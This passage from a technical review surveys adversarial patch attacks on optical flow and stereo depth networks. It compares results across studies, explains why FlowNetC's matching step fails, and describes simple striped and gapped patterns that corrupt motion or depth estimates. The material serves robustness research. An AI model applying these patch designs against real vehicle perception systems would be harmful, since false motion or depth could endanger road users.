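The smallest patch covers about 0.1% of the frame and doubles FlowNetC's error, but even the largest, at nearly 5% of the frame, adds only 1.5 pixels to PWC-Net's error. SpyNet and Back2Future had slightly higher errors with the 102-pixel patch than with the 153-pixel one, so differences of a few tenths of a pixel in this table probably mean little.

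Ranjan and colleagues tested the "universal" patch, optimised on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together, in a more realistic setting by moving it between frames as if it were attached to a static object in the scene. FlowNetC's EPE rose to 86.12, even though the patch wasn't optimised on that network. However, FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC module, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than a result on an unrelated network would be. FlowNet2's EPE reached 36.13, while PWC-Net's stayed at 11.01, although the patch was optimised on both. When the patch stayed fixed relative to the camera, the errors were somewhat lower, at 77.78 for FlowNetC and 30.99 for FlowNet2, so realistic motion didn't weaken the attack.

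The moving patch barely changed the EPE of two classical methods. It went from 4.52 to 4.66 for EpicFlow, which starts from sparse matches between the frames, and from 9.20 to 9.17 for LDOF. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that classical approaches are robust to these attacks, but they tested these methods only with a patch made for neural networks. The result shows that this patch doesn't transfer to EpicFlow or LDOF, but a pattern optimised against them might increase their error more.

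### How far the damage spreads

An average over the whole image could in principle rise because of enormous errors under the patch alone. A rough calculation makes this unlikely for FlowNetC. The 102-pixel patch raised its EPE by 67.85 pixels and covers 2.1% of the frame. If all of the extra error lay under the patch, the error there would have to rise by

67.85 / 0.0212 ≈ 3,200 pixels

on average, which is two and a half times the width of the frame. (The patch is a disc, which covers only 1.7%, and that makes the figure about 4,100.) This treats all pixels alike, whereas KITTI has true flow for only some of them.

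Ranjan and colleagues measured the error caused by the moving universal patch with and without the patch's own pixels. Leaving those pixels out lowered FlowNetC's average EPE from 86.12 to 80.69, and FlowNet2's from 36.13 to 34.18. The pixels under the patch had larger errors than the rest, but there were too few of them to change the average much. In some images, a patch covering about 0.5% of the frame changed the flow over as much as half of it. The attack worked best with the patch in the centre.

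By the same arithmetic, the other networks look less safe than their averages suggest. The 102-pixel patch raised PWC-Net's average error by only 0.83 pixels, or 7%, but Ranjan and colleagues observed that the damage stayed within the patch's region. If all of the increase lay there, the error in that region rose by about 39 pixels. Software that looks for objects moving against the background could well react to false motion of that size.

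A patch can even lower the average error. PWC-Net's EPE was 11.03 on clean frames and 11.01 with the universal patch in view, though it was 11.08 outside the patch. Presumably the patch covered parts of the scene that the network had got wrong and replaced them with a flat surface whose motion it could estimate.

### A preprocessing error and weaker results

Schrodi and colleagues repeated the white-box attack and found that the original had scaled the input images incorrectly. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 were trained on pixel values between 0 and 1, with the average of each colour channel subtracted. Ranjan and colleagues gave them values between −1 and 1, which doubled the usual contrast of the images.

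Correcting this changed the results a lot. Schrodi and colleagues moved the patch across each image in steps of 25 pixels and kept the location with the highest error, which should give larger errors than random placement. With the 102-pixel patch, they found:

| Network and input scale | No patch | Patch at the worst location |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, as in the original attack | 14.52 | 94.51 |
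| FlowNetC, corrected | 11.50 | 52.66 |
| FlowNet2, as in the original attack | 11.82 | 27.59 |
| FlowNet2, corrected | 10.07 | 12.40 |

On the corrected scale, FlowNet2 loses 2.3 pixels of accuracy in the worst case, so most of its apparent weakness came from the preprocessing. Part of the difference came from the patches themselves, since two runs of the same procedure can produce patches of quite different strength. Even with the wrong scale, the new patch reached only 27.59 at the worst location, while the original reached 38.57 at random locations.

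FlowNetC remains vulnerable, and Schrodi and colleagues say the original finding still holds for it, but they measured a smaller effect. In a separate experiment, they placed a 102-pixel patch at random, as Ranjan and colleagues had, and FlowNetC's error rose by about 14 pixels to 25.95. The increase in the original study was 68 pixels.

The retest also included FlowNetS and RAFT. At the worst location, the 102-pixel patch raised the error of FlowNetS from 14.33 to 17.35, SpyNet from 24.26 to 27.47, PWC-Net from 12.55 to 18.08 and RAFT from 5.86 to 8.48. Ranjan and colleagues had attributed the weakness of FlowNetC and FlowNet2 to their encoder-decoder design, and thought the pyramid protected the other networks. But FlowNetS is also a plain encoder-decoder with no pyramid, and it held up well. Schrodi and colleagues traced the problem to FlowNetC's matching step instead.

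Kim, Cintas and colleagues got similar results in *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space*, where they attacked frames to test a patch detector. Their errors on clean KITTI frames match those of Schrodi and colleagues to the second decimal, so both groups probably used the same versions of the networks. With a 153-pixel patch, FlowNetC's error rose to 38.85, FlowNet2's to 12.24, PWC-Net's to 17.01 and RAFT's to 8.85. On the animated Sintel benchmark, FlowNetC's error rose from 3.18 to 42.45 and RAFT's from 1.66 to 2.85. RAFT's errors were mostly close to the patch, on a moving car in one example and on a character's arm and face in another.

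### Newer networks and a different measure

Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, attacked seven networks, including RAFT and two of its successors, GMA and FlowFormer. Their main subject is whether two defences work, but they also attacked every network without a defence. They measured how far the patch moves a network's output from its own clean prediction, leaving out the pixels under the patch:

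shift = 1/(N − |P|) · Σ ‖fᵢ − fᵢᴬ‖, summed over the pixels i outside the patch P

where N is the number of pixels in the image, f the prediction on clean frames and fᴬ the prediction under attack. With patches 100 pixels across on KITTI, the shift was 73.74 pixels for FlowNetC and 0.33 for RAFT. They also published the same attacks as EPE against the true flow, which allows a comparison:

| Network | Shift outside the patch | EPE without patch | EPE with patch |
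|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 15.42 | 84.48 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 11.10 | 12.64 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 24.03 | 25.11 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 13.26 | 15.27 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

In the examples shown, RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer correctly estimate zero flow for the static patch and leave the flow around it intact. SpyNet, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC also estimate zero flow for the patch, but the zero flow extends into the surrounding area.

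FlowNetC's error is again as high as in the original study. Its clean error of 15.42 is closer to the 14.52 that Schrodi and colleagues measured with the wrong input scale than to the 11.50 they measured with the right one. Incorrect preprocessing may therefore explain the high error here too, although other differences in the set-up could also be the cause.

Scheurer and colleagues tried up to ten combinations of optimiser, step size and method for keeping pixel values in range, trained four patches for each, and reported the strongest setting. FlowNetC's average shift ranged from 8 to 76 pixels across the ten settings, so testing only the weakest would have made it look fairly robust. RAFT's ranged from 0.24 to 0.34 pixels, so no setting came close to causing a serious failure.

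Results on other datasets mostly agree. Patches moved FlowNetC's output by 67 to 70 pixels on Sintel, HD1K's street scenes and Spring's rendered scenes. They moved the other networks' outputs by less than 2 pixels, except GMA's, which moved by 4.72 pixels on the harder version of Sintel.

The exception is Driving, a synthetic dataset on which even the unattacked networks are off by 37 to 111 pixels. There, the patches moved the newer networks' output by about 3 to 5 pixels. They moved FlowNetC's output by 93 pixels on one version of the dataset but by only 3.64 on the other. On the same frames that gave the 3.64 figure, patches constrained to be smooth so that they would get past a defence moved it by up to 5.34 pixels. The unrestricted search should have done at least as well, so it evidently missed stronger patches. A low score in any of these tests could likewise come from an incomplete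 search rather than a robust network.

### Why errors from different papers can't be compared directly

Schrodi and colleagues report that a patch raises RAFT's end-point error (EPE) by 2.62 pixels, while Scheurer and colleagues report an increase of 0.17 pixels for a patch of nearly the same size on the same dataset. Several differences in method could contribute to the gap.

The largest difference between the two tests is probably the network's weights. Researchers release several versions, or checkpoints, of a network, each trained on different data. Schrodi and colleagues used a version of RAFT that was not fine-tuned on KITTI, and its error before the attack is 5.86 pixels. The version that Scheurer and colleagues used starts at 0.63, which suggests that it had already been trained on KITTI, perhaps on the same frames used in the test. A patch might do less damage on scenes that the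 network was trained on. *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* (Bauer, 2025) similarly argues that results on different datasets can't be compared when the networks were fine-tuned differently. RAFT's error rises by 45% in Schrodi and colleagues' test and 27% in Scheurer and colleagues', but the first increase is fifteen times the second in pixels.

Tests also differ in where they place the patch. FlowNetC's error was 52.66 with the patch at the worst location and 25.95 at a random one. To find the worst location, Schrodi and colleagues needed the true flow of each image and had to run the network once for every position. An attacker who has to choose one spot in advance can't do this, so the random figure is closer to what such an attacker could expect. The worst-case figure is better for deciding whether a network is safe.

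In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) prefer to measure the shift from the clean prediction rather than EPE, because EPE mixes accuracy with stability. They give the example of a model that always outputs the same value. No attack can change its output, but it is useless as an estimator, so the shift should never be reported alone.

Finally, researchers have to decide how to treat the pixels under the patch. If a static patch counts as part of the scene, its correct flow is zero, so even a perfect network's output changes when the patch is added. RAFT predicts an average flow of 32.4 pixels on KITTI's test frames. With that much flow, a patch covering about 2% of the frame would shift a perfect output by roughly 0.6 pixels on average, nearly twice the shift that Scheurer and colleagues measured for RAFT outside the patch. If the patch counts only as an attack, a defence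 should restore the flow of the scene behind it. Scheurer and colleagues excluded the region to avoid assuming a correct flow for it. Schrodi and colleagues included it and set its true flow to zero.

The ranking of the networks is the same despite all these differences. FlowNetC fails badly in every study. The error of PWC-Net, SpyNet, RAFT and, with correct preprocessing, FlowNet2 rises by a few pixels at most.

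### A transparent patch and a joint attack on depth

Two papers from 2021 changed the form of the attack. Wortman, in *Hidden Patch Attacks for Optical Flow*, made the patch partly transparent. Each pixel under such a patch is a blend of the scene and the pattern:

I′ = (1 − α)·I + α·p

With the opacity α at 1, this is an ordinary patch. At 0.3, each pixel value in the patch is 70% scene and 30% pattern, so the pattern can change it by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A transparent patch falls between the two kinds of attack discussed earlier because it is confined to one region like an ordinary patch and limited in strength like a faint perturbation.

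Wortman varied the transparency during optimisation so that the pattern would work against any background. The attacker could then reuse one pattern for many objects. Transparency makes the patch harder for people to notice, but this white-box demonstration gives little evidence about whether a network like RAFT would be more vulnerable to a transparent patch. Lower opacity only restricts how much the attacker can change each pixel, so an opaque patch of the same size should be at least as strong if the optimiser finds the best pattern.

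Yamanaka, Takahashi and colleagues used a single patch, pasted into the input images, to mislead both a flow network and a monocular depth network, which estimates distance from one image (*Simultaneous Attack on CNN-Based Monocular Depth Estimation and Optical Flow Estimation*, 2021). The same group's earlier paper, *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), attacked only depth networks. That patch was designed to cause errors only immediately around it, unlike the patches of Ranjan and colleagues.

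A joint attack matters because a vehicle could use one estimate to check the other. Suppose a camera moves straight ahead by a distance T between frames. A static point at depth Z that appears r pixels from the point the camera is heading towards then has a flow of

r·T / (Z − T)

pixels outward. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, T is about 1.4 metres. For a point 200 pixels out, the flow is 15 pixels if the point is 20 metres away and 33 pixels if it is 10 metres away. A patch that makes a wall at 20 metres look as if it were at 10 would also have to more than double its flow, or the two estimates would contradict each other. Fooling both networks at once is a weaker result than making them agree on the same false scene, and Yamanaka and colleagues claim only the former.

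### Patches are missing from the newer benchmarks

Robustness benchmarks would be well suited to testing patches because they run many networks under the same conditions. RobustSpring, by Oei and colleagues, applies 20 corruptions to high-resolution rendered video and tests nine flow networks, six stereo networks and two that estimate motion in three dimensions. All the models were sensitive to corruptions. The corruptions cover colour, blur, noise, image quality and weather, but do not include patches. The closest is probably spatter, which also covers parts of the view, but its shape is not optimised to cause errors.

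*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 checkpoints on three datasets with nine adversarial attacks and 23 corruptions, and found that the methods with the best scores on standard benchmarks lack reliability. The abstract doesn't mention patches, so this finding may not apply to them. If it did, it would be hard to reconcile with the patch results above, where RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer are both the most accurate networks and the least affected on KITTI.

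The newest network in these patch studies is FlowFormer, from 2022. None of the studies tested SEA-RAFT, WAFT or FreeFlow, so there is no good reason to assume that these networks are more or less robust than RAFT.

### What pasted patches cannot show

Pasting gives the attacker several advantages over using a real object. The network receives exactly the pixel values that the optimiser chose, unaltered by printing, shadows or lens blur. Even the moving patch of Ranjan and colleagues is only partly realistic. They place it at a random spot in the free space between the camera and the scene, so it may hang in the air above the road. A real sticker on the windscreen would usually be out of focus.

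The tests also treat each of the 200 KITTI frame pairs separately, placing the patch at a random location in each and averaging the results over unrelated scenes. A camera on a car approaching a poster would record it in dozens of consecutive frames, at a different size and angle each time. An average EPE of 82 could come from a patch that works throughout the approach or only in some frames. Software that combines estimates over time might filter out the intermittent errors.

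No vehicle acts on the output in these tests. Reversed flow on a building may have no consequences, while a small false motion in the car's own lane could make it brake. End-point error (EPE) gives both errors the same weight per pixel, and it doesn't measure whether another sensor would have corrected the mistake.

Because of these limits, digital tests are better evidence that a printed patch will fail than that it will work. If a pattern hardly changes RAFT's output with perfect colours and no blur, printing it is unlikely to make it stronger. But FlowNetC's failure on edited frames doesn't prove that a printed patch would have the same effect.

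## Experiments on why patches work: repeated patterns and matching

Ranjan and colleagues blamed FlowNetC's weakness on the encoder-decoder design after observing how a patch changed activity inside several networks. Schrodi and colleagues blamed the matching step instead. Their evidence is much stronger because they altered the networks and checked whether the weakness went away or appeared.

### The Zero-Flow test

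Ranjan and colleagues designed the Zero-Flow test to watch a patch act on a network when nothing moves. They made an image I of random noise, pasted their universal patch into it to get a second image Ĩ, and gave the network the same image as both frames. The true flow is then zero everywhere, so a network that the patch doesn't affect should give

F(Ĩ, Ĩ) = F(I, I) = 0

They also expected the output of every layer inside the network to be the same with and without the patch.

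In FlowNetC, the encoder spread the patch's influence further with each layer, until it covered the whole image. The decoder's upsampling layers narrowed the affected area but strongly amplified the activity. The flow-prediction layers combined both effects, producing a large error over much of the image. In PWC-Net, activity in the matching layers stayed low with or without the patch. The coarse levels of its pyramid predicted large motions in both cases, and the finer levels seemed to correct them.

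Based on this and their attack results, Ranjan and colleagues recommended building classical ideas such as pyramids and correlation into flow networks. The advice about correlation is odd in hindsight, because FlowNetC already has a correlation layer.

The test is weak evidence about causes. Any visible object changes a network's features where it appears, so a change in the inner layers doesn't necessarily mean something has gone wrong. Noise is also an unusual input, and averaging it over large blocks gives an almost uniform grey with little to match, which may be why PWC-Net's coarse levels failed even without a patch. More importantly, FlowNetC and PWC-Net differ in many ways, and comparing their activity can't show which difference matters. One clue, from the appendix, is that the FlowNetS modules inside FlowNet2 seemed less vulnerable than the FlowNetC module, although both are encoder-decoders.

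This fits the result when Schrodi and colleagues attacked FlowNetS alone. FlowNetS has no matching layer, and its end-point error (EPE) rose by only 3 pixels. An encoder-decoder design is therefore not enough to make a network vulnerable, though the decoder could still amplify errors that start elsewhere, and a pyramid could still limit them.

### Following the damage through FlowNetC

FlowNetC also has a bypass that carries features around its matching layer, and the later layers receive both these features and the matching scores.

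Schrodi and colleagues compared the features of clean and attacked frames before and after the matching layer. They averaged each feature map over the image and measured the distance between the two sets of averages with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. In FlowNetC, the discrepancy rose from 0.246 before matching to 3.331 after it. In RAFT it fell from 0.158 to 0.003, and in PWC-Net it was 0.0 at both points. The measure can depend on the scale of the features, which differs from layer to layer, so the increase in FlowNetC suggests but doesn't prove that the matching layer is responsible.

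In a more direct experiment, the researchers pasted a 102-pixel patch of random noise into the frames and saved the network's features. Then they put an adversarial patch of the same size in the same place and ran the network again, overwriting the features at one point with the saved ones. If the damage passes through that point, overwriting should remove it.

| Features replaced in FlowNetC | EPE |
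|---|---|
| None | 25.95 |
| Encoder output, before matching | 11.31 |
| Bypass around the matching layer | 28.36 |
| Output of the matching layer | 12.67 |

FlowNetC's error without any patch is 11.50. Replacing the output of the matching layer removed about 90% of the error that the adversarial patch had added, while replacing the bypass didn't reduce it. The noise patch is a good control because it hides the same part of the scene as the adversarial patch, so the two runs differ only in the patch's pattern.

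This experiment shows that nearly all the damage in FlowNetC occurs through the matching scores. That doesn't necessarily mean the matching layer itself is badly designed, since replacing the encoder's output worked at least as well. A different encoder might produce features that the same layer can match correctly. The experiment also doesn't show which property of the pattern causes the damage.

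### Why repetition confuses matching

Optimised patches contain many similar parts. Schrodi and colleagues suspected that such a patch matches itself in many places, and related this to the aperture problem. Through a small hole, a viewer cannot tell whether straight stripes are also sliding along their own length, but a hole large enough to show the ends of the stripes makes the motion clear.

A row of 15 pixels is enough to show the effect. Let + stand for a bright pixel and − for a dark one. Stripes fill the middle seven pixels, and the pixels on either side are irregular:

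− + + − / − + − + − + − / − − + +

If nothing moves, the second frame contains the same row and the correct offset is zero. Matching the central pixel means comparing a small window around it with the second row at several offsets. The score at each offset is the dot product, with + counted as 1 and − as −1. A window of three pixels contains only stripes, while a window of 11 reaches past them on both sides.

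| Offset | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 3 pixels | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Score with 11 pixels | 1 | −3 | 11 | −5 | 1 |

With the small window, the correct offset ties with two others for the best score. With the large window, it scores 11 and the next-best offsets score 1. The stripes are the same in both cases, and only the amount of context has changed.

In two dimensions, the small window does even worse. Tall vertical stripes look the same at every height, so if the search covers offsets from −2 to 2 in both directions, 15 of the 25 offsets match equally well. Strictly speaking, the aperture problem is only the ambiguity along the stripes, and the false matches across them come from the repeating pattern.

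In a network, the receptive field of the features serves as the window. Before matching, it measures 31 by 31 pixels in FlowNetC, 106 by 106 in RAFT, and 631 by 631 at the first level where PWC-Net matches features. In FlowNetC, about a third of the positions on a disc 102 pixels wide have a receptive field that lies entirely inside the disc. In RAFT no position does, and PWC-Net's receptive field is taller than the frame, which is 384 pixels high. RAFT also compares each position with the entire second frame and pools the scores over larger areas, which gives it more context.

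Ties in matching explain wrong flow only on the patch itself. Schrodi and colleagues propose that flow far from the patch is also wrong because the layers after matching spread the ambiguous signal into the surroundings, where ambiguous matches then outnumber correct ones. This is plausible and fits the amplification that Ranjan and colleagues saw in the decoder, but none of the experiments isolates this step.

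### A striped patch drawn by hand

If repetition is the cause, a repetitive pattern should work without any optimisation. To test this, Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of thin, vertical black and white stripes. They moved it over a grid of locations in each KITTI image and recorded the error at the median and worst locations. The results below are for a disc 102 pixels wide.

| Network | No patch | Median location | Worst location |
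|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 9.95 | 9.60 | 13.08 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 14.64 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.08 | 21.63 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 23.28 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |

The stripes double FlowNetC's error at the median location. At the worst location they cause nearly as much error as an optimised patch (52.66), and at a width of 153 pixels they cause slightly more. An attacker would therefore need neither FlowNetC's weights nor any queries to it. For most of the other networks, the error at the median location hardly changes or falls, which can happen when a patch hides a difficult part of the scene.

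FlowNet2 is more vulnerable than the optimised attacks suggested. An optimised patch had raised its worst-case error only to 12.40, so the optimisation evidently failed to find a much stronger pattern that a person could draw. This vulnerability also fits the matching explanation, because FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC module.

The effect of patch size also fits this explanation. At the median location, FlowNetC's error is 11.66 with a 25-pixel disc, 15.81 with 51 pixels, 23.41 with 102 and 30.97 with 153. The smallest disc is narrower than FlowNetC's receptive field, so every feature vector includes some of the surrounding scene, and the disc has almost no effect. But the receptive field can't be a sharp threshold, because the optimised 25-pixel patches of Ranjan and colleagues doubled FlowNetC's error. The incorrect input scaling in that study may have increased their effect.

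Schrodi and colleagues then varied the stripes. Wide stripes did less damage than thin ones, diagonal stripes less than horizontal or vertical ones, and some colour pairs less than black and white. The error also rose steeply with contrast. Ties between matching scores don't explain this rise, because faint stripes repeat as regularly as bold ones. But the scores are dot products, so they grow with the strength of the features being compared. Part of the damage may come from very high scores on the patch that outweigh the scores around it, and not only from several equal peaks.

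Not every repetitive pattern works. Scheurer and colleagues made a checkerboard patch by hand to trigger defences that look for sharp changes in brightness. It moved the output of an undefended FlowNetC by only 1.19 pixels outside the patch, compared with 73.74 for their optimised patch, and raised its EPE from 15.42 to 16.21. Repetition and high contrast are not enough to make a patch effective. Orientation might be the reason, since the dominant bands in a checkerboard run diagonally and diagonal stripes were also weaker. Neither study tested this, and the spacing of the squares could also matter.

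### Repairing FlowNetC

Robust FlowNetC keeps the matching layer and gives it more context. Its encoder has four convolutional layers at each of three resolutions, where the original has one. The filters after the first layer shrink from 5 by 5 pixels to 3 by 3, but the extra layers still enlarge the receptive field from 31 pixels to 103. Schrodi and colleagues also switched to RAFT's training procedure. They regard the patch less as a classical adversarial attack than as a way of making local matching harder, so they expected any improvement in accuracy to help.

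The new network is more accurate on clean frames and far more robust. To attack it, the researchers optimised more than 20 patches of each size and kept the three strongest. The error at the worst location was 12.16 with a 102-pixel patch and 12.11 with a 153-pixel patch, compared with 9.95 without a patch. A common problem with such tests is that a network can seem robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for optimising patches. The hand-drawn stripes rule this out because they don't depend on gradients.

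In these tests the patch stayed still, so a network might have done well by learning to predict zero flow for strange discs. Schrodi and colleagues therefore let the patch move by up to 50 pixels between the frames, rotate by any angle and change slightly in size. In the examples they published, Robust FlowNetC followed the patch's movement correctly even when it went against the motion of the surroundings, but errors in estimating rotation caused slight errors on the patch. When the patch moved like part of the static scene, the worst-case errors rose to 13.60 and 14.57. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the increase to patches near the edge of the first frame that had left the picture by the second.

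Robust FlowNetC changes both the encoder and the training, so its success alone doesn't show which change mattered. Schrodi and colleagues compared six encoders with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels, including one with the original layout, at 31 pixels. They published the results only as a plot, in which the worst-case error generally falls as the receptive field grows. However, the error has local peaks at 31 and 87 pixels, where it is higher than at 19 and 75 pixels respectively. The encoders at these two peaks are the only ones with 5 by 5 filters, so filter size, or something that changes with it, seems to matter too.

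A further experiment separates context from accuracy more clearly by using dilation to enlarge FlowNetC's receptive field. Dilation spaces out the pixels each filter reads, without adding layers or weights. At a dilation rate of 8, FlowNetC became much less accurate, with an error of 18.81 on clean frames. Optimised patches at the worst location raised the error only to 23.40 for 102 pixels and 22.66 for 153. Patches of random noise gave 23.32 and 22.30, so the adversarial pattern had little effect beyond that of noise. A larger receptive field can evidently protect FlowNetC even when accuracy gets worse.

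### Making RAFT vulnerable

Schrodi and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, trying to give RAFT the weakness of FlowNetC. They replaced RAFT's encoder with FlowNetC's original one and removed its context encoder, a separate branch that passes features to the refinement step without matching them. This made everything before the matching volume the same as in FlowNetC but kept RAFT's matching, refinement and training.

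The modified network was almost as accurate as the original RAFT on clean frames, with an error of 6.33 instead of 5.86. But with the 102-pixel striped disc at the worst location, its error reached 19.12, compared with 8.69 for the original. Good training and repeated refinement therefore don't guarantee robustness when the features used for matching are poor.

Each change on its own had a modest effect, with worst-case errors of 10.09 and 10.50. RAFT did not fail badly with the small-receptive-field encoder as long as it kept its context encoder, which suggests that information from outside the matching volume can make up for ambiguous matches. At the median location, the stripes raised the modified network's error by only 0.7 pixels, compared with 12 for FlowNetC. Some part of RAFT after the encoder therefore still limits the damage. It could be the comparison with the whole frame, the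 pooled scores or the refinement, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Replacing an encoder also changes its layers and filters, not just its receptive field, and so changes the kind of features it learns. Together, the experiments make a strong case that FlowNetC fails because its encoder produces features that match a repetitive patch in too many places. The claim that the width of the receptive field determines whether this happens rests mainly on the six encoders and the dilation test, which all used variants of FlowNetC. For PWC-Net and RAFT, the claim remains a reasonable hypothesis.

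### Why some locations hurt every network

Even the robust networks lose accuracy when the striped disc is at the worst location. RAFT's error rises by 2.8 pixels and PWC-Net's by 4.3, though neither has a small receptive field. This is partly because the test moves the 102-pixel disc in steps of 25 pixels, trying nearly 600 positions in each frame, and keeps only the highest error, which would make even a harmless object look harmful.

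Objects also increase the error by hiding part of the scene. Maps of the error at each location show that it depends heavily on the image, and that areas of fast motion are the most sensitive. A disc over a fast-moving car hides much of the texture that a network needs to track it, and context can't fully replace that texture. In the dilated FlowNetC, this loss seems to account for almost all of the increase in error, since random noise raised the error as much as an optimised patch did. Schrodi and colleagues didn't publish the same comparison for RAFT or PWC-Net, so the share of those networks' worst-case error that comes from the stripes is unknown. They consider such cases hard to exploit physically and similar to the errors that flow networks already make in difficult frames.

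### Networks the explanation has yet to face

Matching volumes remain common in flow and stereo, according to *FAST* (2026), and some new designs use compact versions. *TinyFlow* (2026) describes a flow network for small devices that compares features over a fixed window of offsets at several scales. To save computation, it keeps only one set of scores for horizontal offsets and one for vertical offsets, which reduces the scores per position from 81 to 18 when the search radius is 4.

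If the explanation is right, the robustness of such a network depends on how much of the scene each feature vector covers before matching, and on whether a second source of information can help choose between equally good matches. Knowing that a network has a matching volume or scores well on a benchmark would not be enough to predict its robustness. Striped discs of several sizes would be an easy first test, with noise discs in the same places to show how much of the error comes from hiding part of the scene.

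## Digital tests: patches pasted into stereo pairs

Most attacks on stereo networks have changed the left and right images separately, which isn't possible with a poster. Newer studies instead paste one pattern into both images of a recorded pair, with the same offset a real object would have. Their results seem to conflict on whether a patch made for one network also works on others. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *DepthVanish* that it does, while Liu and colleagues found that patches optimised pixel by pixel almost never do.

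### One pattern in two views

Let p(x, y) be the pattern in the coordinates of the left image, and d the true disparity at that point. The same point of the surface appears d pixels further left in the right image. If L and R are the attacked images, then

L(x, y) = R(x − d, y) = p(x, y)

at every patch pixel that both cameras can see. Liu and colleagues call this stereo consistency. In their KITTI tests they take d from the scene, which amounts to painting the pattern onto the surfaces already there. Xing and colleagues instead simulate a flat poster at a chosen distance and use KITTI's calibration data to work out where its corners fall in each view.

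Under this constraint, the attacker can hardly make a point's features differ between the two views. Deep inside a large patch, the receptive field contains only the pattern, so the encoder receives almost the same input from both views and produces almost the same features. Small differences remain because the surroundings enter the receptive field near the patch's edge, and because the disparity is rarely a whole number of steps on the coarse feature grid. The attacker therefore has to make a wrong match score at least as well as the correct one.

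### How a repeating pattern creates false depths

Repetition is the obvious way to do this. Let C(x, d) be the cost of matching pixel x at disparity d, where a low cost means a good match. If the texture repeats every s pixels along the row, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + s) ≈ C(x, d + 2s)

and the same holds for d − s and d − 2s. Xing and colleagues call this periodic ambiguity. It is the same problem that striped discs cause for flow networks, except that a stereo network searches only along the row, so repetition in the vertical direction creates no false matches.

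The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. For KITTI's cameras, focal length times baseline is about 390 pixel-metres, so an object 7 metres away has a disparity of 390 / 7 = 55.7 pixels. Suppose its texture repeats every 28 pixels:

| Match | Disparity | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| One repeat too low | 27.7 pixels | 14.1 m |
| Correct | 55.7 pixels | 7.0 m |
| One repeat too high | 83.7 pixels | 4.7 m |

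The false depths stay in the same proportion to the true depth as the object moves. At 14 metres, the disparity and the spacing of the repeats are both half as large, so the match at the lower disparity puts the object at 28 metres. But the same object would produce different false depths for a camera pair with a different baseline.

When several matches tie, the network can still find the right depth by using the edges of the patch, where the pattern stops, or the depth of the surroundings. Even if these cues don't break the tie, the result may be right by accident. PSMNet averages the candidates, so if it rates all three in the table as equally likely, it outputs 55.7 pixels, the correct answer. If it splits the probability equally between only the lower two, it outputs 41.7 pixels, or 9.4 metres. To push the depth in one direction, a pattern has to make the network rate the false matches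 on one side as more likely than those on the other.

### DepthVanish: repeats with gaps between them

Xing and colleagues found that plain repetition hardly affects RAFT-Stereo. They filled a patch with copies of a texture, pasted it into KITTI pairs and tried different gaps between the copies. In their example, the patch is 7 metres away:

| Layout of the copies | Depth predicted by RAFT-Stereo |
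|---|---|
| No gaps | 7.1 m |
| Horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
| Vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| Both, forming a grid | 14.1 m |

A row of pixels crosses vertical gaps but runs alongside horizontal ones, which may explain why the vertical gaps matter more. The patterns ranked in the same order at longer distances when the researchers averaged over several gap widths. At a true depth of 20 metres, the network predicted about 24 metres with horizontal gaps and often about 30 with vertical ones. With a grid, the prediction passed 40 metres at a true depth of 23. The effect was weak when the patch was close to the cameras, where a wrong depth is most dangerous. It also varied a lot with the width of the gaps.

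It isn't clear why gaps help. A disparity 28 pixels too low would give the predicted depth of 14.1 metres, but the experiment doesn't show that the network's error equals one repeat of the pattern. Gaps add sharp edges at regular intervals, which could strengthen the false matches, or they could weaken the cues that the network uses to choose between matches. Xing and colleagues list the lack of a theory as a limitation of their work.

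The full attack, also called DepthVanish, optimises the texture and the gaps together. Its stated goal is zero disparity across the patch, which corresponds to infinite distance. However, the main term of the objective, as written, minimises the squared difference between the network's output with the patch and its output on the clean scene, so it rewards a patch that looks as far away as the background. The objective also includes an entropy term, which pushes every value towards black or white, and a total variation term, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours large, even areas. Together, these two terms make the gaps emerge as part of a single tile, which the attack then repeats. Without the entropy term, the attack on RAFT-Stereo became much weaker.

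Xing and colleagues tested the attack on 40 KITTI pairs and five networks, including STTR, which compares the views using attention layers. The simulated poster was about a metre across and 5 metres away, so it covered about 5% of the image. They compared the attack with a grid with fixed gaps, in which they optimised only the texture, and with a patch made from Berger and colleagues' full-image perturbation.

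| Network | D1, Berger and colleagues | D1, fixed grid | D1, DepthVanish | EPE, fixed grid | EPE, DepthVanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 6.2% | 3.4% | 55.3% | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| DeepPruner | 8.3% | 55.4% | 97.1% | 38.6 | 67.2 |
| AANet | 6.8% | 60.6% | 66.4% | 53.8 | 56.5 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 5.8% | 40.1% | 89.3% | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| STTR | 4.6% | 5.2% | 92.4% | 45.3 | 69.3 |

D1 is stricter in this table than usual. A pixel counts only if it is wrong by more than 3 pixels and 5% and also appears several times further away than it is. The fixed grid scores only 3.4% on PSMNet, despite an average error of 48 pixels, because few patch pixels appeared far enough away to count. D1 here measures whether the patch vanished, so readers can't compare it with D1 in other studies.

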